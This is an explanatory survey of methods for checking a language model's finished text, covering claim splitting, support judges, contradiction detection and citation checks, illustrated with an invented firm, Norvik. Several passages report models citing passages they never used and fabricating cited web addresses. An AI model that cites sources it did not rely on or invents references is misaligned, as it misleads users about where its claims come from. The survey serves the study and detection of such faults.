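# Tracing the claims in a model's text after it is written: detecting unsupported assertions, contradictions and drift

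## What a claim can be traced to after the text exists

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text. People use them to write reports, answer questions from a set of documents and work through problems in written steps. The output tends to read smoothly whether or not it is right, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to check it afterwards. Researchers have developed many methods for this.

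The unit of checking is the claim, a self-contained statement that a reader can judge true or false or compare with evidence. An unsupported assertion, which most papers call a hallucination, is a claim that the designated evidence does not back, whether or not the claim is true. A contradiction is a pair of claims in one text, neither withdrawn, that cannot both be true under the same conditions. Drift is the text's gradual departure from its question, its sources or its own earlier statements. Finding these faults and working out what made the model write a particular claim are separate tasks that need different evidence.

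### How a claim gets into the text

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the network reads everything so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the network again. The standard formula for the probability of a whole text of $L$ tokens, as in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026), is

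$$P(\text{text}) = p_\theta(t_1)\; p_\theta(t_2 \mid t_1)\; p_\theta(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) \cdots p_\theta(t_L \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{L-1})$$

where $t_1$ is the first token, $t_2$ the second and so on, the upright bar means "given", and $\theta$ stands for the network's trained weights. The logarithm of each factor is that token's log-probability. It is zero if the model was certain of the token, and the less likely the token, the further it falls below zero. For a finished text, a single pass through the network returns the log-probabilities of all the tokens together, so measuring how likely a sentence was costs much less than writing it again.

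The tokens to the right of each bar include both the input and the model's own earlier output, which tracing has to keep apart. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) writes the probability of the next token (leaving out some indices) as $\pi^\theta(w_k \mid w_{1:k-1}, p, I)$, which separates the model's earlier tokens $w_{1:k-1}$ from the prompt $p$ and the other available information $I$. A claim can therefore originate in the input, in the model's earlier text, or in its parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its weights without reading it in the input.

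Every token depends on all three, because the model uses its weights to process text as well as to recall facts. Saying that a claim "came from" the input means that the model would have written something else with a different input. This is sometimes unclear, because the input and the weights may each have been enough alone to produce the claim.

### The Norvik text

An invented firm, Norvik, makes this concrete. A user asks "What did Norvik buy in 2020?" and supplies one source, which reports that Norvik bought two hospital-software startups that year. The model answers with five claims:

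1. Norvik bought two startups in 2020.
2. Both make hospital software.
3. They cost $40 million.
4. After its three purchases of 2020, Norvik hired staff.
5. Hospital software is a good investment.

Each claim can be checked for support in the source. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) count a claim as supported only if the source strongly implies all of it, so that a careful reader would infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge. Claims 1 and 2 meet this standard. The price in claim 3 does not, although nothing in the source contradicts it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, call such a statement undetermined, rather than supported or contradicted. They also distinguish support from truth. Norvik may well have paid $40 million even though the source does not support that figure, and a source that is wrong can fully support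 a false claim.

Checking whether the claims are consistent with one another doesn't require a source. Claim 1 has two purchases and claim 4 has three, but this is a contradiction only if claim 1 is a complete answer to the user's question. If Norvik also bought a warehouse, both claims could be true. Consistency is also weak evidence that the source supports the claims. If the model had written "three" throughout, the text would have been consistent and still wrong about the source. Claim 5 doesn't conflict with anything, but it is drift because the user didn't ask for investment advice.

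A support check determines whether the $40 million is supported, but not where it came from. The figure might come from the weights, if the training data contained something about a similar firm. The model's own previous sentences might also have led to it, since texts about acquisitions often go on to give a price. Claim 4's "three" might be a misreading of the source or an unlucky draw among plausible numbers.

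*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced terms that much of the later literature uses. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution finds sources that influenced the model to produce it. The paper discusses contributive attribution to training data, while *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same distinction to passages in the prompt. Either kind of source can exist without the other. If the model misread a number in the source, a corroborative search finds no support for the claim, but a contributive search can still lead to the misread sentence.

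### Support from a source the model never used

The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose Norvik were a real, well-known firm whose purchases were covered in the model's training data. The model could then write claim 1 from its weights, find the user's document in the prompt, and cite it. The document would support the claim but would have played no part in producing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages for the model to answer from.) In the paper's example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that gives the same fact. The answer and the citation look identical whether the model took the fact from the document or already had it and looked for a match. Under the paper's definition, a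 citation is faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it.

In a controlled test, Khan and Bhuyan (2026, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*) show that a model can cite a passage that doesn't support its answer. Their model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words of the answer into another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that never mentions Ledger, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Across four question sets, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 10.7% of claims.

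Wallat and colleagues had reported rates of up to 57%. Their figure and Khan and Bhuyan's come from different models, and Wallat and colleagues counted only the reruns in which the planted words reappeared in the answer. Khan and Bhuyan dropped this filter because the same words reappeared in 60–74% of answers in control runs with nothing planted. The model had chosen those words in the first place. The planting test shows that the citation marker can follow surface wording, but it does not show that the answer itself came from memory.

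Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether claims in a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. They picked a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, typically a date, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and repeated the question. If the model reported the false value, they counted the claim as coming from the passages. If it kept the original, they counted the claim as coming from memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

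The edit creates a conflict between the source and the model's memory that was absent from the original run, and the measured rate depends on how odd the edit is. For one model (Qwen2.5-7B), the rate rose from 4.6% when dates were shifted by 2 to 5 years to 16.3% when they were shifted by 120 to 200 years. These figures measure how often the model followed its memory over the source when the two disagreed, not the share of claims that ignored the source when they agreed.

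Abbas and colleagues also tested a standard support checker, a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and it could not tell claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. They argue that this failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote, leaving the checker no mismatch to find. That seems right for ordinary, unedited sources, and a better checker would not help there. But their experiment supports the argument less directly than they suggest, because the checker read edited passages that no longer contained the value asserted from memory. A good checker should have noticed that mismatch. Three other checkers did no better, and this part of the result looks like a weakness at spotting a changed date.

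A reader who only wants to know whether Norvik bought two startups may just need a source that supports the claim. What caused the model to make the claim also matters to someone who corrects the source and expects the model's answer to change, or who treats the citation as evidence that the model reads its documents.

### What an examiner has to work with

Which of these questions anyone can answer depends on what survives of the process that made the text.

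| What the examiner has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The text only | Looking for contradictions and for drift away from the text's own opening |
| The text and its sources | Checking whether the evidence backs each claim |
| A log of intermediate steps | Finding the step at which an unsupported claim first appeared, and a path from a supported claim back to a source |
| The ability to rerun the model, or to read log-probabilities | Testing whether a claim depends on a given passage or sentence; estimating how unsure the model was |
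| The weights and activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) | Looking for the internal computation behind a particular token |

The log matters once a system works in stages. Suppose the answer about Norvik came from software that first summarized forty news articles and then merged the summaries. Comparing the final text with the articles reveals that "three purchases" is wrong, but finding where the third purchase entered requires the summaries. Metropolitansky and Larson, who treat such a process as a graph of texts, studied one that produced over 100,000 intermediate outputs. Even a complete log records what each step received but not what it used, so a path through the log shows how a claim could have been derived without proving what caused it.

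Researchers usually sort access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define black-box access as querying a model and seeing its outputs, grey-box as limited access to internals such as log-probabilities, and white-box as full access, including activations and the ability to train the model further. Usage varies, though. Belikova and Rykov classify methods that need token probabilities as white-box, while Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call their method black-box although it reads log-probabilities. It is therefore safer to check what access a method needs than to rely on its label.

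Users of closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, usually have little more than the text and the sources. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells programmers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have switched reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest released model, does not allow. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text. An Anthropic support page adds that, for affected accounts, its servers reject a conversation if the user has changed anything before an earlier block of reasoning, unless the user drops that block. According to a software vendor's changelog, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude models from version 4.6 on also cannot be given a partly written answer to continue, so users cannot restart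 the Norvik text after claim 2 to see what comes next.

Charnock and colleagues report that developers frequently restrict even professional outside evaluators to black-box access. Anyone who still has the original prompt can run one coarse experiment by editing the source and asking the whole question again, which is all that the date-swapping test of Abbas and colleagues requires. Someone who has only the finished report cannot run this experiment.

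### Interventions and scores

Editing the source and asking again is an intervention, which means changing one thing on purpose and measuring what changes downstream. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels at which to look for the effect. To test whether claim 1 led to claim 4 in the Norvik text, an examiner can delete claim 1 and measure how the log-probability of claim 4's exact wording changes. The examiner can also delete claim 1, let the model write many fresh continuations (rollouts), and count how often a third purchase appears. Finally, the examiner can look inside the network at how the representation of one sentence affects that of a later one. The results can differ, since a deletion may make one wording less likely while the model keeps making the same mistake in other words.

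Most papers score methods that only flag faults by their precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that the detector flags. Claims 3, 4 and 5 of the Norvik text are faulty, so a detector that flags claims 2 and 3 has a precision of one half and a recall of one third.

Many detectors give each claim a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which to raise an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Abbas and colleagues had a support checker read only the passage that each claim cited, and its AUROC for spotting claims made from memory was 0.532 (95% interval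 0.415 to 0.646). That interval includes 0.5, so the checker may have done no better than guessing.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that are faulty, while AUROC does not. Suppose the base rate is 8%, close to the 8.2% of claims from memory that Abbas and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B. Among 1,000 claims, 80 are then faulty. A detector that catches 80% of the faulty claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones raises 64 correct alarms and 92 false ones, for a precision of 41%. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound claims, its precision would be 89%. This hypothetical detector is stronger than the best kind of signal that Abbas and colleagues found, which compares the model's probabilities for the disputed token with and without the sources and had an average AUROC of 0.79. They concluded that this signal is not accurate enough to act on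 at base rates like these.

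## Splitting a text into claims and checking them against evidence

The Norvik text was already divided into five numbered claims, but ordinary answers are written in prose, where a single sentence can contain one claim that the evidence supports and another that it doesn't. The usual solution is a pipeline of programs that selects sentences containing checkable statements, splits them into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, retrieves evidence, and passes the claim and evidence to a judge, normally another model.

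A well-known early example is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that carry one piece of information each, and other annotators compared every fact with English Wikipedia. The score of a text $y$ is the share of its facts that the chosen source supports:

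$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of facts in the text, $C$ is the source, and the bracketed term is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search engine PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are long obsolete, but the reason for splitting text into facts still holds. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on each sentence would often have been partly wrong.

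The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source never conflicts with itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they roughly meet these conditions. They also built an automatic version whose overall scores came within 2% of the human ones. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an overall score, so that figure is weak evidence that the verdict on any single claim is correct.

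### From sentences to claims that stand alone

Later work focused more on extracting the claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which takes each sentence of an answer, together with the user's question and some neighbouring sentences, and runs it through a series of language model prompts.

In the selection step, the model is prompted to decide whether a sentence contains anything that evidence could verify. If only part of the sentence is verifiable, the model rewrites it to keep that part. "Hospital software is a good investment" would probably be dropped from the Norvik text. That is right for fact-checking, but a search for drift would have to use the unfiltered text. People find this step hard too. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences for whether they contained factual claims. Their agreement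 on Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one.

Next, Claimify looks for ambiguity. A phrase may have an unclear referent, as in "They will update the policy next year", or the grammar may allow two readings. The model tries to settle the meaning from the context, and succeeds if a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation. Otherwise, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. This can let unsupported claims through. For example, "They cost $40 million" could mean $40 million each or $40 million together. If the model couldn't decide, the judge would never check this price, the only one in the Norvik text, even though the source doesn't support it. Users therefore need to see which sentences were dropped, because those sentences haven't been checked.

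The last prompt splits what remains into separate claims. Consider claim 4, "After its three purchases of 2020, Norvik hired staff." A splitter that returns only the main clause, "Norvik hired staff", loses the error, because the wrong number is in the introductory phrase. A good splitter also returns "Norvik made three purchases in 2020". It is less clear where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim per state, but also into "California exists". They left atomicity out of their evaluation partly for this reason, and partly because earlier work had not found that finer splitting reliably improves fact-checking.

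Each claim must also make sense without its neighbours. Claim 2, "Both make hospital software", doesn't identify the companies when it stands alone, so a search engine could match it to any two companies. Dropping a qualifier causes a subtler error. If claim 1 becomes "Norvik bought two startups", without "in 2020", an article that counts five purchases over a decade appears to refute it. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *LAQuer*, when they let users highlight a phrase in an answer and ask for its source. Their system first had to rewrite "They deserve to know what they are eating" as a statement about consumers.

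To judge whether a claim includes enough context, Metropolitansky and Larson propose a test that doesn't rely on intuition. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence for each version separately, and compare the verdicts. Missing context counts as a fault if it changes the verdict. In their example, a podcast discussion of electric vehicles yields the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and call the claim false, although the original sentence was accurate.

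A claim can get the same verdict as the sentence it came from even when the evidence found for it is irrelevant to that sentence. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a search may return a building architect named John Miller, which supports the claim but not the sentence. Claimify reduces this risk by putting inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that readers can see what the model added.

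### Dependencies between claims

Scoring each claim separately treats the claims as independent. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested this assumption in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* because their method replaces claims that a model is unsure about with vaguer ones, which could make other claims unintelligible. In ten biographies by the open model gpt-oss-120b, containing 619 claims in all, they found 114 pairs in which one claim supplies a referent, role or event that a reader needs to interpret the other. The claims that supplied this context numbered 65, or 10.5% of the total.

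For 15 of the 114 dependencies between claims, some setting of the method left the dependent claim intact while making the claim it relied on vaguer or removing it. The reader lost the meaning in only 4 of these. This is reassuring for biographies, where nearly every claim is about the same person. A financial report that defines a quantity on one page and reuses it on the next probably has more dependencies, and ten texts from one model are too few to show how common the problem is in general.

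Goren and colleagues counted dependencies of meaning between claims, but claims can also depend on each other for their truth. FActScore provides some evidence of this. Its annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the prompt or depended on an earlier unsupported fact. They marked 14.0% of InstructGPT's facts as irrelevant. Min and colleagues report that facts unrelated to the prompt were rare for that model, so most of the 14% followed from an earlier error. Judging by the published percentages, these facts still counted against the score, so one early mistake could lower a text's score by several points.

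### Judges

The judge decides whether the evidence backs the claim. It can be an entailment classifier, which usually detects contradiction as well as implication. Abbas and colleagues tried this kind of checker on claims made from memory. Alternatively, the judge can be a large language model that is given the claim, the evidence and a written instruction.

Prompted models tend to do better than entailment classifiers on subtle cases. Metropolitansky and Larson sampled 80 extracted claims and labelled by hand whether each one followed from its original sentence. An entailment classifier disagreed with their labels on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while a prompted GPT-4o disagreed on 5. The sample is small, and GPT-4o was checking claims it had extracted itself. Goren and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b search Wikipedia freely to check each claim. On 500 hand-labelled cases,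 it had a precision of 0.922 and a recall of 0.905.

In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do not split text into claims, arguing that splitting introduces errors and that people read sentences. Their tool pairs each sentence of a finished answer with each sentence of its sources and labels the pair as support (+1), contradiction (−1) or irrelevant (0). For an answer of $n$ sentences and a source of $m$ sentences, this gives an $n \times m$ grid that shows which source sentences support or contradict each answer sentence.

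A conventional classifier labels one pair of answer and source sentences at a time, which takes about 73 runs per answer in the eTracer paper's data. eTracer labels every pair in one run. It puts the entire answer and all the sources into a single input with a marker after each sentence, and a small output layer predicts the label for each pair from the network's representations at the two markers. The label for a pair can therefore take other sentences into account. This context is useful because supporting and contradicting sentences often look alike, and because the evidence for one statement may be spread over several sentences.

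To measure the effect of the shared input, Chu and colleagues trained the same network on the same data but gave it one pair at a time. They also prompted two large models with seven worked examples. Scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 100.

| Method | F1 on support | F1 on contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 78.10 | 74.50 | 76.30 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 78.14 | 85.55 | 81.85 |
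| Same network, one pair at a time | 72.31 | 70.04 | 71.18 |
| eTracer | 75.58 | 89.20 | 82.39 |

eTracer matches Qwen3-235B overall at about 1/600 of the size. Its advantage comes entirely from contradictions. On support it trails both prompted models, and it misses almost a third of the supporting sentences.

The contradiction score needs some caution because annotators wrote most of the contradictions in the data set. The human-written answers came with only 94 natural contradictions in their sources, against 4,565 supporting pairs, so the team had annotators write 3,246 more in paragraphs added to the sources as new documents. A network that sees the whole source might learn to recognize an added paragraph rather than a contradiction. Shuffling the source sentences, which breaks up paragraphs, lowered the contradiction score by about 19 points and the support score by about 5, which fits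 this worry. The team took the drop as proof that the network uses the structure between sentences, and both explanations could be true. The 24 natural contradictions in the test set are better evidence. eTracer found 18 of them, and the version that checks one pair at a time found 1. Precision is also likely to be lower in use, since contradictions made up only 2% of the natural evidence pairs but 42% of the finished data set.

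Labelling whole sentences also has a drawback. If the source supports only half of a sentence and doesn't address the rest, a supporting link can make the whole sentence look covered. An experiment with 30 people suggests that readers are prone to such mistakes. Participants decided whether to cite sentences as written, some of which had both supporting and contradicting evidence in the sources. They correctly rejected 27.9% of these when they had only the documents, 23.4% when supporting sentences were highlighted, and 51.9% when contradicting sentences were highlighted too. The difference between the first two figures may be due to chance. The highlights came from human annotations instead of eTracer's output, so participants missed nearly half of the conflicts even with perfect highlighting.

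### What a "not supported" verdict leaves open

Many pipelines use only two labels. The checking agent of Goren and colleagues returns "unsupported" both when it finds evidence against a claim and when it finds no evidence. In the Norvik text, this gives the same label to "three purchases", which the source contradicts, and the $40 million, which the source does not mention.

Min and colleagues read 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that annotators had marked as not supported, to see what the label covered in practice. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact. In 7, annotators had read the entire page and inferred that the fact was wrong because the page didn't mention it. For example, neither Julia Faye's page nor the page on the film *Cleopatra* mentioned the other. Another 5 were subjective statements, which the system had often copied from Wikipedia. Three were annotation errors,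 usually because the information was missing from the person's own page. For example, the page on the newspaper *Românul* confirms that Zamfir Arbore worked there, but his own page doesn't.

So fewer than half of these verdicts rested on a sentence that contradicted the fact. The others depended on where the annotators looked and how much they expected the source to contain. With an automatic checker, an earlier step may also have removed a date or a name from the claim, so that the checker searched for the wrong thing. Before treating a claim as false, a user should ask what the checker searched and whether the claim still means what its original sentence meant. The verdict also doesn't show how the claim got into the text. Finding that out takes a record of intermediate steps, like the one VeriTrail uses. If there is no evidence to search, the only option is to estimate the model's uncertainty,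 which requires different methods.

### Support from the source and truth about the world

Even a perfect judge needs to know which evidence counts. Belikova and Rykov use "faithfulness" for support from the given source and "factuality" for truth about the world. If a later newspaper article shows that Norvik also bought a small scheduling company in December 2020, which the user's source missed, the two checks give opposite results.

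| Claim | Check against the user's source | Check against the later article |
|---|---|---|
| Norvik bought two startups in 2020, and nothing else | Supported | False |
| Norvik made three purchases in 2020 | Contradicted | True |

The right check depends on the task. Someone who asked for a summary of the document wants "three" flagged, because the document doesn't contain it. A checker that searches the web would accept the number and miss the model's misreporting of its source. But a checker confined to the document would reject the true number, which is what a user would rather have if they want to know what Norvik bought. FActScore measures agreement with Wikipedia, and Min and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that truth should be relative to a source that users trust. The scores therefore measure factuality only as far as Wikipedia is correct and complete.

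### Why scores from different tests don't compare

Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score describes the detector and its test set together, and they trace the differences to granularity, typology and provenance. They use *provenance* to mean how the errors in a test set came about, not a claim's path back to a source.

Granularity is the size of the unit that a test scores. When the unit is a claim, the splitter determines how many claims there are, so the score can change even if the text doesn't. The source supports two of the five Norvik claims, or 40%. If the splitter breaks claim 1 into "Norvik bought startups", "It bought two" and "It bought them in 2020", the score rises to 4 out of 7, or 57%. If the selection step also removes the investment advice, the score rises to 4 out of 6, or 67%.

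Marking stretches of text causes similar trouble. In one illustration, the same prediction scored anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marked characters, words, names or sentences. Belikova and Rykov then took 154 texts in which several annotators had marked the hallucinated parts, and scored one annotator's marks against the others' as if they were a detector's output. Under exact matching, the average F1 was 0.288 when the reference was what most of the others had marked and 0.071 when it was everything any of them had marked. Their proposed measure accepts any prediction that lies inside a marked region, and scores on it rose from 0.410 to 0.750 with the same change. They also show that a detector can get a perfect score on this measure by marking a single character in each region.

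A test's typology is its set of error labels. If the only labels are "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated", the test can't show that a detector catches contradictions but misses invented details. RAGTruth, a set of annotated model answers, labels conflicts with the source separately from baseless additions and grades each as evident or subtle.

The errors in a test set may be natural, provoked or planted. Natural errors are the ones models make on ordinary tasks. PsiloQA provokes errors by withholding the context a model needs to answer. Other designers write the errors themselves or instruct a model to insert them, and a detector may then learn to recognize traces of the insertion, a concern that also applies to eTracer's added paragraphs. Belikova and Rykov explain why scores should differ across these conditions, but they did not run detectors to measure how much a given detector's score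 drops between planted and natural errors.

### Citations

A citation is a claim that a certain source exists and supports the statement next to it. Many systems cite sources that do not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. They requested each address and, if it failed, looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a failed address as fabricated only if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

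Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of the addresses were fabricated by this definition, and 5.4% to 18.5% failed to load. The ten systems, from the generations of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, are no longer current. Agents that search in many steps and write long reports had a pooled fabrication rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for models with ordinary search, but there were only two such agents, Google's at 13.3% and OpenAI's at 3.5%. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that block automated visitors. However, their method can also overcount, since a real page that the archive never captured counts as fabricated.

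The correction method is a small program called urlhealth, which runs the same two checks and returns one of four labels: live, dead but archived, probably fabricated, or unknown. The model can call urlhealth while writing and replace the addresses that fail. On 435 questions, the share of addresses that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano also called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses were still not live.

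Some of the remaining failures are among the addresses labeled unknown, which made up 10% to 20% of the total, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocked robots. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the failure rates. The program also tests only whether a page loads, so a model could pass by replacing a dead address with any live page on the subject, even one that doesn't support the sentence.

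References to papers may not include a web address, so they need a different check. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) extracted the references from 17,842 papers published at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and compared the titles with bibliographic databases. They flagged a reference if no title in the databases was at least 90% similar, then searched for the flagged ones by hand. They found 295 papers with at least one reference that doesn't exist, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Most flags were false alarms caused by scanning errors and imperfect matching. Only 123 of the 2,256 papers with a single flagged reference (about 5%) had a real problem, compared with 59 of the 77 papers with four or more. A single flag is therefore a reason to look up the reference, not to accuse anyone. Sakai and colleagues add that authors may have copied a bad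 entry from a search engine or a reference manager.

After confirming that a cited source exists, a checker has to read it to see whether it supports the claim. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models long documents cut into numbered chunks and had them cite chunks as they answered. A model judge scored precision as the share of cited chunks that bear on the statement, and recall as 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on whether the cited chunks together support the statement fully, partly or not at all. The judge's score matched the human annotators' exactly in 81% of cases.

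Citing single sentences worked badly. In one example, a model answered correctly about a man named Alberic III and cited the sentence that names him, but the relationship in question appeared in a later sentence that didn't repeat his name. This is the "Both make hospital software" problem, now in the evidence. Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. In all 16 combinations of model and amount, the best chunk was longer than the shortest one available, and it was usually four to eight sentences. For Llama-3.3-70B, statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences had an F1 of 0.398 with two-sentence chunks and 0.677 with four-sentence chunks.

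Part of that gain may come from the scoring, because a four-sentence chunk counts as relevant even if only one of its sentences is. Recall doesn't have this flaw, since the judge reads all the cited text together. Chunk size affected citation quality but hardly changed answer correctness. A checker that reads only the cited sentence will therefore reject some citations that would pass if it also read the surrounding sentences. A citation that passes may still point to a passage the model never used, and detecting this requires changing the input and observing the effect.

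## Finding contradictions within one text

Checking a text against itself needs no outside evidence, so it still works when the sources are no longer available. It can also reveal errors that a support check can't confirm. If a report gives two different prices for the same company and none of its sources mentions a price, a support check flags both figures as unsupported, but the conflict between them proves that at least one is wrong.

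### What counts as a contradiction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, wrote a strict definition into the instructions for an automatic judge. Their benchmark, PatternEval, tests how models answer questions about images, and it looks for four faults in the final answer. One of them is the hard contradiction, a pair of passages that meets all of these conditions:

- Both passages concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
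- Both use the same conditions, time and way of measuring.
- They cannot both be true.
- The text neither withdraws one of them nor presents it as a mere alternative.
- The judge can point to both passages.

A judge can quote both claim 1 (two startups) and claim 4 (three purchases) from the Norvik text. The claims cover the same year, and the text retracts neither. Whether they count the same thing depends on the user's question, which makes "two" the total. PatternEval's judge sees the question as well as the answer, but a checker that receives only the extracted claims would have good reason not to flag the pair.

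PatternEval's examples of contradictions include an answer that gives a total of six circles in an image, then lists three on the left and four on the right, and a solution that derives $x = 3$, verifies it, and ends with $x = 5$. An answer that is wrong but consistent doesn't count, and neither does a hedge such as "probably two, possibly three". Two different positions for an object can also both be right if the text makes clear that one is from the observer's viewpoint and the other from the object's own.

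The fourth condition matters most in reasoning traces. Suppose a model writes "Norvik made three purchases. Wait, that was wrong, the third closed in 2021. So it made two." The two numbers conflict, but this is a correction because the model has withdrawn the first. *AbductionBench* (2026) makes the same exception. Its judge reads a numbered list of reasoning steps and marks each step that a later one contradicts, unless the model goes back and acknowledges the conflict. The exception applies only if the model stops relying on the claim it withdrew. If the Norvik trace later divides by three to get an average price, that step contradicts the one that settled on two, and the conflict is unresolved.

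Models used as judges are unreliable at detecting contradictions, even when they have a written definition. Wang and colleagues had people label 2,500 answers and then tested five models as judges, most of them both with and without the accompanying image. The judges' F1 for contradictions was between 56.1% and 62.5%, compared with at least 81.6% for repetition and at least 90.2% for reasoning that had leaked into the answer. One judge, Hy3, caught 69.8% of the contradictions, but about half of its flags were wrong (48.8% precision). The test set was deliberately rich in faulty answers, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary text.

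### Comparing claims in pairs

The most direct way to find contradictions is to extract the claims, as a support check does, and give a judge every pair. The five Norvik claims make ten pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of claims. Because the judge sees only two claims at a time, the distance between them in the text doesn't matter, but the judge also lacks context from the rest of the text.

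Pairwise comparison also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more claims. Suppose the answer about Norvik gives the price of one startup as $15 million, the other as $20 million, and both together as $40 million. Any two of these prices are consistent, so even a judge that makes no mistakes on pairs will miss that all three can't be true.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a contradiction from a work of fiction that depends on three facts. A box of books is labelled "Donations 1983", and a character later recalls that her grandmother gave the books away when she was in middle school. These two passages conflict only because the character was in middle school in the late 1970s.

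### Keeping a record

A program can instead keep a table of what the text has asserted and check each new claim against it. After claim 1, the table has an entry for Norvik, number of purchases, 2020, with the value two. Claim 4 gives the same entry the value three, so the program flags the conflict. This takes one lookup per claim rather than a comparison with every earlier claim.

The check depends on matching each new claim to the right entry. If the text uses "acquisitions" in one place and "purchases" in another, the program may create two entries and never compare them. If the program leaves out the year, a text that reports a firm buying two companies in 2020 and three in 2021 appears to contradict itself. Some contradictions don't fit in a table, such as when a text calls Norvik a cautious buyer and later describes it buying whatever came on the market.

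Records of relations can reveal conflicts among three or more claims. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues asked models to compare pairs of events, places or relatives. For events, they recorded each answer as an arrow from the earlier event to the later one. If the arrows form a loop, no order of events fits all the answers. For example, a text may put Norvik's hiring after its purchases, the purchases after an office move, and the office move after the hiring. Any two of these claims are compatible, but the three together are contradictory.

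The inconsistency score is the share of arrows that point backward in the best order the algorithm finds:

$$I = \frac{|E_{\text{rev}}|}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of events and $E_{\text{rev}}$ is the set of backward arrows. The Norvik loop has three events and one backward arrow, so its score is 1/3. Finding the best order is computationally intractable for large graphs, so Lin and colleagues approximate it, which makes their score an upper bound on the true score. They applied the method to separate answers, but it would work equally well on claims from one text.

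This kind of graph only handles relations that chain together, such as before and after or north and south. It wouldn't catch the contradiction in the startup prices. To catch that, the program would need a rule that the parts add up to the total, and someone has to write a rule like that for every kind of calculation the text might contain.

### Asking a model to read the whole text

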